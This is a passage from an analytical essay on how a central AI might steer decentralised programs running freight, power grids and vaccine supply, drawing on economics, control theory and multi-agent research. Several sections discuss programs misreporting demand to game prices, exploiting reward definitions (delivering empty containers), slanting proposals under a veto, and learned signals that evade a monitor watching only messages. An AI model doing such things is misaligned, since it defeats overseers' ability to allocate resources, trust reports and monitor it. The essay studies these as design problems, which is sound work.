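Delegation is one way to supply the missing variety. If the centre picks one of 8 responses and applies it everywhere, it has 3 bits of variety. A thousand programs that each choose separately among the same 8 responses have 3,000 bits in total. The law gives only the minimum variety needed, though, and the extra variety is useless if the programs choose badly.

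In *The Status of Requisite Variety*, Dewhurst (1991) objected that the law of requisite variety is "a limited tautology" and that designers who treat it as an empirical truth may overlook good options. Ashby would have accepted part of this, since he wrote that the law does not depend on experiment and concerns only the possible arrangements of a table. Principia Cybernetica Web also rejects the popular version of the law, that a controller always needs as much variety as its environment. A bacterium can do little more than change the rate of its random movements, yet it finds food and avoids poisons in complicated surroundings. A centre with few options may therefore manage well if most disturbances die down without help.

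Distance delays communication with the centre, and no improvement in AI can remove that delay. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, and the far side of the world is 20,000 kilometres away, so a round trip takes about 0.2 seconds, and longer in practice because real cables don't follow the shortest route. This hardly matters for a vaccine shipment, but the equipment that protects power lines often has to cut off a short circuit within about a tenth of a second, and a lorry at 90 kilometres an hour travels 5 metres in 0.2 seconds. Decisions about protecting power lines and driving lorries therefore have to be made locally.

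Old information can also turn a sensible correction into a harmful one. Suppose a depot is 100 doses short, and each day the centre adds enough doses to cover any shortage in its records, or removes any surplus. With current records, the shortage is gone the next day. If the records are a day old, the centre sends 100 doses, still sees the old shortage the next day, and sends 100 more. The depot then swings between a shortage of 100 and a surplus of 100 for ever. A centre that keeps track of its earlier orders can avoid this mistake, but it still can't respond to news that has yet to arrive. Gogoll (2026), in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, lists reaction time as a part of Hayek's case separate from the difficulty of collecting the facts. Most of the reaction time would come from gathering data and computing a plan, because six days of computation is a much longer delay than 0.2 seconds in a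 cable.

### What advanced AI changes

AI makes the most difference to bandwidth. Hayek's man on the spot could tell a central board only a small part of what he knew, but a freight program can send all its records. An ordinary gigabit connection can carry a day's signals from Ashby's ten signallers in less than a thousandth of a second. Ashby also estimated that a dictator has only one person's capacity to regulate a country, but a central AI running a million copies of itself would not have that limit.

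Copying may matter even more, because the centre could install a copy of itself at every port, where it would see the faulty door seal and react without waiting for a distant computer. Hayek's argument requires the decision-maker to be near the facts, but not to have separate goals or a right to refuse orders. Copying therefore weakens the case for independent programs, though not the case for local decisions. Pooled learning has a similar effect. If a program at one port finds a better way to load refrigerated containers, every other port can use it the next day. The drawback is that once every port loads containers the same way, nobody is trying alternatives.

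More data does not guarantee that the centre will notice what matters. Gogoll gives the example of a software developer who knows that a system keeps users' data for 72 hours after they delete it. The developer sees this as a technical compromise rather than a question of privacy, so the people in the organisation who decide on privacy never learn of it. An AI that reads every record would do better than a busy manager, but it would still have to recognise the one entry about a door seal as a threat to the vaccine supply.

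There are two difficulties that better AI may not solve. One is self-reference. A planning AI learns what people want largely from records of what they chose when they had to pay, and Ova argues that if it replaced the markets, it would eliminate the source of its own data. Ova presents this as an argument rather than a theorem, and accepts that a reliable way to discover preferences without making people choose under a budget would refute it. The argument is most convincing against a centre that replaces every market. A centre that ran only power grids and freight would still get new data from what households bought. Large companies already plan on an enormous scale under similar conditions. Walmart is run internally by plan, as Ova notes, but prices outside the company constrain that plan, whereas a global AI that decided everything would have no outside prices to learn from.

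The other difficulty is that preferences change, partly in response to what the system provides. People who get a reliable electricity supply buy refrigerators, and then want different food and more electricity. A centre can ask people more often and predict their answers better, but its own decisions change those answers. The economy would also become more complicated as AI improved. The computer that could solve the Soviet plan in a tenth of a second would have to handle far more products and contracts than the Soviet planners did, many of them created by other AIs.

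### A planner against two markets

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compared a planner with two markets in the same simulated economies. Each economy had 150 sectors, ten regions and 140 firms. The planner received demand figures with an average error of about 3 per cent and calculated how much each sector should produce, including the materials that sectors supply to one another. In the ordinary market, firms adjusted their output and prices over ten rounds. The second market had smoother prices and more hedging, modelled as a fixed extra supply. A separate program scored the results on eleven kinds of loss, including unmet demand, inequality, corruption and administrative cost, and combined the scores using 25 sets of weights.

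| | Planner | Ordinary market | Market with more hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss in ten training economies | 0.102 | 0.307 | 0.268 |
| Mean loss in five further economies | 0.110 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
| Share of essential demand unmet in a fuel crisis | 0.077 | 0.781 | 0.672 |

The planner beat the better market in every economy and under every set of weights. A search found no conditions that reversed this result, although the planner's loss reached 96 per cent of the market's in one economy with scarce capacity, under one set of weights. The planner also won in each of 100 further economies.

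Fernández Salguero does not regard this as evidence that planning is better, and lists several ways in which the design favoured the planner:

- The planner used the full table of which sectors supply which others. The firms did not buy materials from each other at all, so they could not respond to a bottleneck.
- The program assigned the 140 firms to the 150 sectors at random. In a typical economy 61 sectors had no firm, close to the 59 that probability predicts, and no new firm could enter them.
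- The planner had a rule that raised the supply of essential goods towards 94 per cent of demand, which the scoring rewarded directly. The markets had no rationing or emergency purchasing.
- The program fixed the planner's violations of people's rights at zero, so no test could find one.
- The planner got credit for its total output, including materials that other sectors would use up, although the scoring compared output with final demand.
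- Four of the five types of economy in the later test had already appeared in training, and the program simply set some of its pass marks to "true".

The sectors without firms account for much of the result. They received almost nothing except informal supply and hedging, which equalled 10 per cent of demand in the ordinary market and 22 per cent in the other. That 12-point difference is close to the 11-point gap between the two markets in the fuel crisis. The simulation does support the narrower but still useful conclusion that a rule protecting essential goods can prevent severe shortages, and a decentralised system could adopt the same rule.

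The simulation also doesn't test anything between the extremes. Local information reaches the planner only as an averaged correction, and no region has a budget or can appeal against its target. A direct test of partial decentralisation would add regional and sectoral planners with their own information, under a central layer that handles flows between regions, as Fernández Salguero recommends.

### The cost of selfish routing

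The British economist Arthur Pigou described a version of the standard example of what goes wrong without a centre in 1920. Suppose many ships have to cross from one sea to another. The long way round a cape always costs each ship 1. The canal costs each ship *x*, the share of all ships that use it, because more ships mean longer queues.

If a separate program steers each ship and considers only that ship's cost, every program picks the canal, which never costs more than 1. With all the ships in the canal, *x* = 1 and every ship pays 1. To find the best split, take the average cost when a share *x* uses the canal:

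*C*(*x*) = *x* · *x* + (1 − *x*) · 1 = *x*² − *x* + 1.

The average cost has slope 2*x* − 1, so it is lowest at *x* = 1/2, where it equals 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4. Selfish choice therefore costs 1 ÷ 3/4 = 4/3 times as much as the best plan. Computer scientists call this ratio the price of anarchy.

No ship is worse off under the better plan, since ships that go round the cape still pay 1 and ships in the canal pay only 1/2. But the plan would not last without some coordination, because any ship bound for the cape could save money by switching to the canal. A canal toll of 1/2 would produce the same split, so the centre would not have to direct the ships itself.

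Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that a loss of a third is the worst case for a network of any size in which costs rise in a straight line with traffic. The loss can be larger when costs rise more steeply. If the canal costs *x*¹⁰ per ship, which is almost nothing until it is nearly full, the ratio is about 3.5. Ports and power lines close to capacity often behave more like this.

The damage also depends on how many separate programs share the traffic. If *n* programs each control an equal share of the ships and minimise the total cost to their own ships, *n*/(*n* + 1) of all the ships use the canal, and the average cost is 1 − *n*/(*n* + 1)². A single program controlling all the ships finds the best plan, with an average cost of 0.75. The average rises to 0.78 with two programs and 0.92 with ten, and approaches 1 as the number grows. A system with a few large programs may therefore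 need little help with congestion, while one that follows Hayek and passes decisions down to thousands of small programs would need more. This assumes the programs have separate goals; programs built to serve a common goal would have no reason to crowd into the canal.

### Sharing a goal but not information

Even programs with the same goal can do badly if they have different information and cannot communicate. Suppose a storm cuts communications, and the grid and freight programs must keep hospitals supplied using rules the centre set in advance. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that finding the best rules for such a team is NEXP-complete, which makes it far harder than planning for a single decision-maker with full information.

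Counting the possible rules gives some idea why. Suppose each program chooses between two actions at every step and receives one of two readings between steps. Over *T* steps it can face 1 + 2 + 4 + … = 2ᵀ − 1 different histories of readings, and its rules must specify an action for each. Over three steps there are 2⁷ = 128 possible sets of rules for each program. Over five steps there are about two billion, and over ten steps the number has 308 digits. The centre must also choose both programs' rules together, because the best response to a reading depends on what the other program would be doing.

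Some methods are better than trying every combination, but none works quickly in every case. NEXP-complete problems are the hardest problems whose answers a computer can check in exponential time. Mathematicians have proved that no algorithm solves all of them in polynomial time (within a fixed power of the problem's size). A single decision-maker who sees the full state of the system can instead work backwards from the last step, so doubling the number of steps only doubles the work.

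The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not show that any particular grid is hard to run. Grid and freight programs affect each other at a limited number of points, and a planner can exploit that. The best possible rules may also be unnecessary. Guaranteeing rules close to the best is equally hard in the worst case, but engineers often accept rules that have no guarantee but work well in tests.

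The planner in the theorem is already central. It knows how the whole system works and writes every program's rules, so the theorem is not simply an argument for central control. The task is so hard because the programs cannot share their readings once they are running. If they could freely share everything at each step, they would act as one decision-maker, and if their combined readings also revealed the full state, planning would be far easier. A centre that passes information between programs while they work may therefore be more useful than one that tries to write a complete rulebook beforehand.

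Hans Witsenhausen had found in 1968 how strange the best rules can be even for two controllers and two moves. Suppose a vaccine depot's stock is off target by a random amount *X*₀, which follows a bell curve with average zero and standard deviation σ. A port program sees the error exactly and can change it to *X*₁, but pays *k*² times the square of the change. An inland program can then subtract any amount *U* for free, but it sees only *X*₁ plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Both want to minimise the same average cost,

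*J* = *k*² · E[(*X*₁ − *X*₀)²] + E[(*X*₁ − *U*)²],

where E stands for the average. If the inland program had the port program's exact reading, it could subtract the whole error for free and the cost would be zero.

For a single controller with this kind of cost and noise, the best rule is linear, meaning that every correction is a fixed multiple of the reading. With two controllers, a nonlinear rule can do better. In Witsenhausen's example, with σ = 5 and *k* = 0.2, the best linear rules give a total cost of 0.96. If the port program instead moves every positive error to exactly +5 and every negative one to −5, its corrections have a cost of 2(1 − √(2/π)), or about 0.40. The port program is in effect using the size of the stock to send a message to the inland program, which can hardly ever mistake one value for the other. The inland program therefore removes nearly all of the remaining error,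 and the total cost stays at about 0.40.

This counterexample still holds, and researchers now know exactly when. Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2025), in *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure*, confirmed numerically that linear rules are best for some values of σ and *k* and worse than nonlinear ones for others. Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, then proved the exact boundary. When σ is 1/2 or less, linear rules are best for every *k*. When σ is larger, they are best only if *k* is at least a critical value, which rises towards 2 as σ grows. At σ = 5 this value is about 1.98, so Witsenhausen's *k* of 0.2 is far too low for linear rules to be best.

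Lu and Li also showed that, below the boundary, the port program's best nonlinear rule cannot be a "tame" function, a broad class that includes all ordinary algebraic formulas. This is because the ratio of *X*₁ to *X*₀ under the best rule never settles toward a single value, however large the error. Simple rules may still come very close to the lowest cost. Lu and Li cite earlier work by Pulkit Grover, Se Yong Park and Anant Sahai, who found strategies that stay within a constant factor of the optimum for all values of σ and *k*.

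For a global AI, the cheapest remedy is usually a communication link, since one accurate message from the port program would reduce the cost to zero. Where the link is missing or unreliable, programs that learn together may develop signals like the +5 and −5 without anyone designing them. A centre that monitored only messages between programs would miss these signals, because they travel through the stock.

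## How can a centre steer programs without deciding for them?

A centre that passes information between programs still has to make sure they use it to serve the system's goals. Without giving orders, it can set rules, budgets, prices or rewards, contract out tasks, or keep the right to approve or veto what a program proposes. These instruments differ mainly in how much information the centre needs to use them well.

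### Rules and hard limits

The centre can settle a question before it comes up by setting a standing rule. For example, it might forbid the vaccine program from releasing any dose that has been warmer than 8°C. The program applies the rule itself, so it doesn't have to wait for the centre to answer. The centre must know in advance which outcomes are unacceptable, and it needs some way to check for them.

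A hard limit makes the forbidden action impossible, usually by withholding access. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal without experiments, would give programs in sensitive fields access only for the task at hand, which could be as narrow as reading certain rows of a database. A program that hands part of its task to another could pass on only the access that part needs, so an attacker who captured the last program in a chain would gain little. If a program behaved suspiciously, the system would cancel its permissions all the way down the chain. Narrow, temporary access also reduces the harm from tricking a program into misusing a permission it legitimately holds, although a trick that stays within the current task's permissions could still work.

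Rules also fail in cases their authors did not foresee. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from management theory, where it means the range of orders a subordinate carries out without thinking. An AI that accepts every request its rules don't forbid has a very wide zone. Suppose the centre requests that a port be cleared quickly, the freight program tells a storage program to empty the cold store, and the storage program leaves the vaccines on the quay. This doesn't break a rule against releasing warm doses, because no doses have been released yet. Tomašev and colleagues want programs to challenge requests that are permitted but ambiguous. That would catch some of these mistakes, but it would cause delays, and programs would sometimes object to the centre's requests.

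### Budgets and prices

A budget limits how much of a resource a program can use but lets the program decide how to use it. Suppose the grid and freight programs share 10 units of computing power. An extra unit is worth 12 − *x* to the grid program when it has *x* units, and 8 − *y* to the freight program when it has *y*. A centre that knows neither formula might give them 5 units each. An extra unit would then be worth 7 to the grid program and only 3 to the freight program, so moving some computing power from freight to grid would increase the total value.

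Boyd's Stanford lecture slides, *Decomposition Methods*, describe two ways to correct it. In primal decomposition, the centre sets budgets, each program reports how much a little more would be worth, and the centre moves resources to the program reporting the higher value. If the centre moves a quarter of the difference between the two values each round, the grid program's budget goes from 5 to 6, then 6.5, then 6.75, and approaches 7. When the grid program has 7 units and the other has 3, an extra unit is worth 5 in either program, so no further move would help.

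In dual decomposition, the centre announces a price *p* instead, and each program replies with the number of units it would want at that price. A program wants more units as long as the next one is worth more than *p*. The grid program therefore asks for *x* = 12 − *p* and the freight program for *y* = 8 − *p*. The centre then raises the price by a quarter of the excess demand:

new *p* = *p* + ¼(*x* + *y* − 10).

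| Round | Price | Grid program asks for | Freight program asks for | Excess demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 9.5 | 5.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 8.25 | 4.25 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 4.375 | 7.625 | 3.625 | 1.25 |
| Limit | 5 | 7 | 3 | 0 |

The gap between the price and 5 halves each round, and the split settles at 7 units for the grid program and 3 for the freight program. In total, *x* units are worth 12*x* − *x*²/2 to the grid program and *y* units are worth 8*y* − *y*²/2 to the freight program. The final split is therefore worth 59.5 + 19.5 = 79, compared with 47.5 + 27.5 = 75 for equal shares. The centre has found the best split using only the sum of the two requests, without learning either valuation. But if it recorded the separate requests, it could work out both formulas after two rounds, so the method does not keep valuations secret.

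The centre also has to choose a sensible step size. If it changed the price by the whole excess demand instead of a quarter of it, the price would go from 0 to 10, then to 2, and then swing between 8 and 2 forever.

The centre can stop the budget method after any round, because the budgets always add up to the supply of 10 units. The price method starts with requests for 20 units, which would be dangerous on a power grid if the programs acted on them. Boyd suggests adjusting the requests to fit the supply. If the centre cut both requests in proportion after the fourth round, the programs would get about 6.8 and 3.2 units, and the total value would be 0.05 below the best possible.

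Versions of the price method work on a very large scale. In Boyd's application to network traffic, every link has its own price and each sender responds to the sum of the prices along its route, so no central computer has to know how much each sender values its traffic. Palomar reports that researchers have interpreted TCP, the rules by which computers slow down when the Internet is congested, as an approximate version of this method.

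### When prices fail

The price method depends on programs reporting their demand honestly. Suppose the programs don't pay the price, and the grid program makes requests as if it valued an extra unit at 16 − *x*. The price then settles at 7, and the grid program gets 9 units and the freight program 1. The grid program's value rises from 59.5 to 67.5, but the total for both programs falls from 79 to 75.

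Charging the programs removes this temptation but gives them a reason to understate their demand. Nine units at a price of 7 would cost the grid program 63 and leave it a surplus of only 4.5. If it is honest, it pays 35 for 7 units and has a surplus of 24.5. But if it makes requests as if it valued a unit at 8 − *x*, the price settles at 3 and each program gets 5 units. The grid program then pays 15 for units worth 47.5 to it, which raises its surplus to 32.5, but the total value is again only 75. A charge also has no effect on a program that has nothing else to spend its money on.

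*Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game* proves that users who anticipate their own effect on the price of a shared resource still get at least three quarters of the highest possible total value. The proof concerns a mechanism in which users submit payments, so it does not cover the rounds of requests above. But it suggests that a centre can limit the damage from this kind of manipulation by its choice of pricing scheme, even if it cannot detect the manipulation.

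Tasks that cannot be divided cause a different problem. Suppose each program has one task that needs exactly 6 units, and the task is worth 48 to the grid program and 42 to the freight program. Both programs request 6 units when the price per unit is below 7, but only the grid program does when it is between 7 and 8. Total demand therefore drops from 12 to 6 without ever matching the 10 units available, and the price keeps moving up and down around 7. The centre can stop this by fixing the price at 7.50, which leaves 4 units idle.

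Sometimes no set of prices can settle which program gets what. Suppose a port has two berths, and the freight program has a large ship that needs both. The pair is worth 10 to the program, and one berth alone is worth nothing. The vaccine program needs only one berth, and either is worth 6 to it. The best plan gives both berths to the large ship. But to keep the vaccine program from asking for a berth, the centre must price each at 6 or more, and the freight program won't pay 12 for the pair. If the freight program drops out, one berth stands empty and its price falls. The vaccine program then switches to whichever berth is cheaper, until both are cheap enough for the freight program to ask for them again.

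Gul and Stacchetti (1999) identified a condition that rules this out. Market-clearing prices exist if the items are gross substitutes, which roughly means that a higher price for one item never reduces demand for another. The berths fail this test, because a higher price for one makes the large ship give up the other as well. Gul and Stacchetti also proved that no broader class of preferences guarantees such prices, provided the class includes buyers who want only one item. Jagadeesan and Teytelboym (2024) looked at whole bundles of goods and found conditions that also cover some cases where items are needed together. A centre could therefore price pairs of berths as well as single ones, but the number of possible bundles grows very quickly, and the centre would soon be doing much of the planning itself.

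Prices can also mislead even when every program is honest. Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that AI buyers' mistakes cancel out only if those mistakes are independent and not biased in one direction. Suppose both programs run on the same model, which overrates every unit of computing power by 2. The price rises from 5 to 7, but the split stays at 7 units and 3, so no harm is visible. However, a centre that used the price to decide how many computers to buy would buy too many.

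### Auctions and contracts

An auction can handle a whole task at once, because programs bid for the task and not for an amount of something. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, gave AI an early and influential version. It has no permanent centre. Any computer with a task to hand out becomes the manager of that task, and the computer that takes it on becomes the contractor:

1. The manager announces the task with a short description, the requirements for bidders, the information a bid must contain and a deadline.
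2. Idle computers rank the announcements they have received and bid for the task that suits them best.
3. The manager ranks the bids and awards the contract. It can do so before the deadline if a good enough bid arrives.
4. The contractor does the work and reports the results. It can also split the task and become the manager of the parts.
5. The manager can cancel the contract at any time, which also stops any work that the contractor has passed on.

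Smith tried this in a simulated network that mapped road traffic. Some computers had sensors but little processing power, while others could process signals but had no sensors. The computers with sensors bid to the nearest manager, since short distances made communication easier. Each manager then picked a group of bidders that covered its area with a good mix of sensors. Bidders and managers could each choose without information about the other's criterion.

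An announcement may get no bids because all the computers are busy, all rank other tasks higher or none meets the requirements. Waiting helps in the first two cases but not the third, so Smith let managers demand an immediate reply that gave the reason. When the network is very busy, announcements only add to the congestion, so Smith had idle computers advertise themselves instead. Urgent tasks could still wait behind trivial ones. Smith thought the protocol best suited to problems that split into fairly independent parts. It would be a good way to find lorries for a delivery but a poor way to coordinate a port's cranes and power supply from minute to minute.

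Smith's computers shared a goal, so they had no reason to lie about their abilities. Tomašev and colleagues extend the idea to agents that may serve different owners. As in DeepMind's sandboxed agent market, agents would bid for advertised tasks, because the researchers doubt that a central register of every agent's skills and availability would scale. If the winner defaults, the system auctions the task again and the defaulter may have to pay the difference in price. Barely qualified agents could keep passing a task among themselves, so the proposal adds waiting periods before new bids and higher fees for frequent transfers. For small, safe tasks, negotiating would take more resources than the work itself, so the centre should assign them directly.

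The most useful part of the proposal is a rule called contract-first decomposition. A manager may delegate a task only if someone can check the result, and otherwise has to split it until each part can be checked. "Keep the port running well" can't be checked, but "unload these 40 containers by noon, with none above 8°C" can. But every part can pass its check while the whole goes wrong, for example if the 40 containers leave for the wrong city, so someone still has to put the parts together. *SearchSwarm* (2026), which concerns training language models to delegate research, lists this among a delegator's tasks, along with judging when to delegate, how large to make each task and how much background to pass on.

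### Rewards set from above

A centre can also influence programs by deciding what earns them a reward. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Dayan and Hinton (1992), in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, arranged such learners in a hierarchy. Each manager sets tasks for the level below and rewards or punishes it, and only the lowest level acts on the world. The design has two principles:

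- **Reward hiding.** A manager rewards a subordinate for doing the task it set, whether or not the result pleases the manager's own superior. A subordinate that fails at its task gets nothing, even if it happens to achieve what the manager wanted.
- **Information hiding.** A subordinate does not know what task its manager has received. The manager, in turn, does not know how the subordinate did its work, only whether it succeeded and at what cost.

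Dayan and Hinton tested the hierarchy in a maze of 32 by 32 squares. They divided the maze into quarters, each quarter into quarters, and so on. A manager could order a move to a neighbouring region or a search within the current one. At first the hierarchy learned more slowly than a single ordinary learner, because it wasted moves on impossible orders. Later it found the goal much faster, because it could go to another part of the maze without exploring every square on the way. The same happened after the researchers moved the goal. They had made little effort to tune either system and advised caution in interpreting the results.

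Reward hiding lets subordinates become competent even while their managers are still giving bad orders. In a global AI, they would also carry out bad orders well. If the centre tells the freight program to reach the northern port by Friday, the program earns its full reward for doing so even if the port has no power for the refrigerated containers. Information hiding makes this worse, because a freight program that isn't told the purpose of the trip can't detect that the order defeats that purpose. Dayan and Hinton accepted that a subordinate that knew the higher goal could sometimes do better by bypassing its manager. They were more worried that a manager's coarse view might omit details that determine what happens next, which could make the problem insoluble.

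The centre does not need to know how to do the work, but it has to define success, which is hard to do completely. Hadfield and Koh compare an AI's reward to a contract, which can never cover every case. For example, if the freight program is rewarded for each container delivered on time, it is also rewarded for delivering empty ones.

### An economy of language models

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) combines auctions and rewards in a system of language-model agents. The agents all use the same model and differ only in their written instructions, bids and wealth. The instructions specify when an agent should offer to act and what it should then do. At every step, the highest bidder among the agents that offer to act gets control. It pays its bid to the agent that acted before it and keeps any reward from the task itself.

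Suppose a planner bids 2, a calculator bids 3 and a checker bids 4, and they act in that order. The planner pays 2 to the system and receives 3 from the calculator, so it gains 1. The calculator pays 3 and receives 4 from the checker, so it also gains 1. If the answer is right, the checker receives a reward of 10 and gains 6. If the answer is wrong, the checker loses 4. A checker that keeps buying bad work goes bankrupt, and the agents that sold it the work lose a buyer. Credit for success therefore passes back along the chain without anyone having to work out how much each step contributed.

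Between tasks, agents pay rent, and the system replaces bankrupt agents with altered copies of rich agents and corrected versions of failed ones. It sets each new agent's bid just above its strongest rival's, so that the agent wins at least one auction, and never changes the bid afterwards. Qi and colleagues also let the language models write their own bids, but fixed bids worked better.

| Task | Agent economy | Comparison |
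|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (% correct, Llama 3.1 8B model) | 43.9 on average, 57.0 in the best run | 51.9 for one unrestricted agent |
| Financial research (% score) | 52.5 on average, 65.0 in the best run | 45.0 for one unrestricted agent |
| Scientific research (% score) | 8.5 on average, 20.0 in the best run | 1.8 on average, 5.0 in the best run, for agents that share experience |
| Chip design (energy × delay, lower is better) | 39.3 | 43.1 for one unrestricted agent |
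| Moving data between servers (cost, lower is better) | 673 on average, 657 in the best run | 930 for a coding agent that evolves programs |

In most of these tasks, the economy's agents were restricted. In financial research, for instance, each could use only one of four tools. That makes the results impressive, but the paper's claim that the economy beats a single agent at mathematics is based on its best run, and its average run scored eight points lower than the single agent. The mathematics agents also ran on small models that are now old, so stronger models might gain less from this kind of organisation.

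The gains may come more from replacing bad agents than from the auction. In financial research, the average score fell from 52.5 to 48.0 when the researchers removed the auction. It fell to 33.5 when they stopped copying successful agents, and to 26.0 when they stopped introducing corrected versions of failed ones. This fits with the fixed bids, which can't respond to news as Hayek's price of tin does. The range of bids changes only as agents are slowly replaced.

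Qi and colleagues describe the system as free of central control, and nobody assigns the work. But the researchers chose the reward, the rent and the size of the population. In mathematics, changing the rent or the reward lowered the average score by two to five points. I read the experiment as evidence for a centre that sets the terms of competition and leaves the rest alone. The experiment is also encouraging for specialised programs. When the researchers added a financial agent with all four tools, it multiplied briefly and then shrank back to a single copy, while some groups of specialists grew to between five and eight.

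### Approval and veto

The centre can also let programs propose actions but make the final decision itself, either by requiring its approval before a program acts or by letting the program go ahead unless the centre vetoes the action in time. The difference matters most when communications fail, because a program that needs approval stops, while one subject only to a veto continues unsupervised. Approval is therefore safer for irreversible actions, such as destroying a batch of vaccine, and a veto suits work where stopping would do more harm than continuing unsupervised.

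Both require the centre to judge proposals one by one, so they need more knowledge than any other instrument. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests eventually approve them without thinking. This failure is hard to notice because, if one request in 200 is harmful, a reviewer who approves everything unread is still right 99.5 per cent of the time. They would let routine requests through and make reviewers justify their decisions when the system is uncertain or the situation is new. This is sensible, but they did not test it, and it relies on the system to recognise which requests deserve attention. An AI reviewer would not get tired, but it would have to understand each proposal almost as well as the program that made it, so delegation would save little.

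A veto also gives the centre less control than it seems to, because the program chooses what to propose. Suppose the freight program has 4 lorries at a port and its preferred number is 10, while the centre's is 7. If the centre can only accept or refuse, the program can propose 9. The centre would accept, because 9 is only two too many, while refusing would leave the port three short. The centre could instead ask for several options, or it could change the number to 7 itself, though it would then be making the decision.

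| Instrument | What the centre must know | Speed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and hard limits | Which outcomes are unacceptable, in advance | Immediate to apply, slow to change | Harm in a case that nobody foresaw |
| Budgets | What a little more would be worth to each program | Immediate within the budget, slow to revise | A wrong split that lasts until the next review |
| Prices | Total demand and supply | Several rounds of requests | False requests, or tasks that cannot be divided |
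| Auctions and contracts | How to describe a task, compare bids and check results | One round of bidding per task | No suitable bids, or parts that pass while the whole fails |
| Rewards | What counts as success | Slow to learn, then fast | A program that succeeds at the wrong task |
| Approval | The merits of each proposal | As slow as the reviewer | Approval without thought |
| Veto | The merits of each proposal, before it takes effect | Fast unless the centre objects | A late objection, or a poor choice of proposals |

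## Which decisions should be left to the programs?

The centre has to decide how much freedom each program should have before it chooses between a budget, a price and a veto. A program usually has more information about its own work than the centre does, which is a reason to let it decide. But it may aim for something different from what the centre would want in the same situation. Economists call this difference the program's bias, and since the 1970s they have studied how a superior should weigh a subordinate's knowledge against it.

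### Ordering lorries

Suppose a port needs anywhere from 0 to 100 refrigerated lorries for vaccines each day, with every number equally likely. The right order, θ, is measured in hundreds of lorries, so it is uniform between 0 and 1. The vaccine program has the exact value of θ, while the centre has only the range. An order of *a* causes the centre a loss of (*a* − θ)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The program is scored on spoiled doses but not on idle lorries, so it scores best by ordering θ + *b*, where the bias *b* is 0.2, or 20 lorries too many.

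If the centre ignores the program, its best order is 0.5. Its expected loss is then the variance of θ, which is 1/12, or about 0.083.

The centre could instead ask the program for θ and then place the order itself. If the centre believed the answers, the program would add 0.2 to each one. The centre would learn to subtract 0.2, the program would add more, and precise reports would soon be useless. A vaguer report can remain useful. For example, the program could report only "few" when θ is below 0.1 and "many" when it is above, and the centre could order the midpoint of the reported range, 0.05 or 0.55. When θ is exactly 0.1, the program's preferred order is 0.3, which is 0.25 away from both. The program prefers the smaller order when θ is below 0.1 and the larger one when it is above, so it gains nothing by misreporting. The expected loss within a range of length *w* is *w*²/12, and θ falls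 in that range with probability *w*, so the total expected loss is 0.1³/12 + 0.9³/12, or about 0.061.

If the program places the order, it always orders 0.2 too much, and the loss is 0.2² = 0.040.

The centre could also let the program order freely up to a ceiling of 0.8. When θ is below 0.6, the program still orders 0.2 too much. When θ is above 0.6, it orders 0.8, which is right on average because it is the midpoint between 0.6 and 1. The expected loss is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4³/12, or about 0.029.

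| Bias | Centre decides alone | Centre decides after a report | Program decides | Program decides up to the best ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 (ceiling 0.9) |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 (ceiling 0.8) |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 (ceiling 0.7) |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 (ceiling 0.6) |

Full delegation has a loss of *b*², so it beats an uninformed centre only when *b*² is less than 1/12, that is, when the bias *b* is below about 0.29. With a larger bias, the program's knowledge is still useful, but only under a ceiling.

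### Why asking is worse than delegating

The vague report is an example of a general result. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that a biased expert whose claims nobody can check will in effect reveal only which interval the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in the proof that such equilibria exist and repaired it, so the theorem stands. In the lorry example, each interval has to be 4*b* longer than the one below it, where *b* is the bias, so two intervals fit between 0 and 1 only if *b* is below 1/4. With a larger bias, the program's reports carry no information, so the second and third columns of the table agree from a bias of 0.3 onwards.

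With *N* intervals, the centre's expected loss is

1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3.

For two intervals this equals 1/48 + *b*², which is 1/48 more than the loss from full delegation. For three or more, the second term alone is larger than *b*². So whenever the program's reports would be informative, the centre does better to let the program decide. The economist Wouter Dessein proved more generally that a superior prefers to delegate if interests are close enough for informative communication, as summarised in *Communication in the Shadow of Catastrophe* (Deimen and Szalay, 2023). The advantage is proportionally largest when the bias is small. At a bias of 0.05, the loss is 0.016 from asking and 0.0025 from delegating. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2000), an early version of the work, also proposed delegating to an intermediary, which limits the loss of control but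 still lets enough information through.

The gain from delegation depends on the centre keeping its commitment not to override the program's orders. When the program orders 0.7, the centre can work out that the port needs only 0.5, so it has an incentive to cut the order. If it does, the program will order more the next day, and the two will be back to exchanging vague reports. This gives an economic reason for Findeisen's ban on overrides. The centre has this incentive every day, even when the arrangement works.

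The ranking does not hold for every kind of decision. *Accept or Reject* analyses yes-or-no choices and finds that an uninformed superior gets the same outcome from asking as from delegating. Suppose that closing a port is worth θ − 0.5 to the centre and θ − 0.3 to the freight program. The program recommends closure whenever θ is above 0.3. The average θ in those cases is 0.65, so the centre benefits on average from agreeing. It also does better to keep the port open when the program advises that. The port closes unnecessarily 20 per cent of the time whichever of them formally decides. The centre can therefore keep the final say over such choices without losing information, though decisions may take longer.

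### How much freedom to allow

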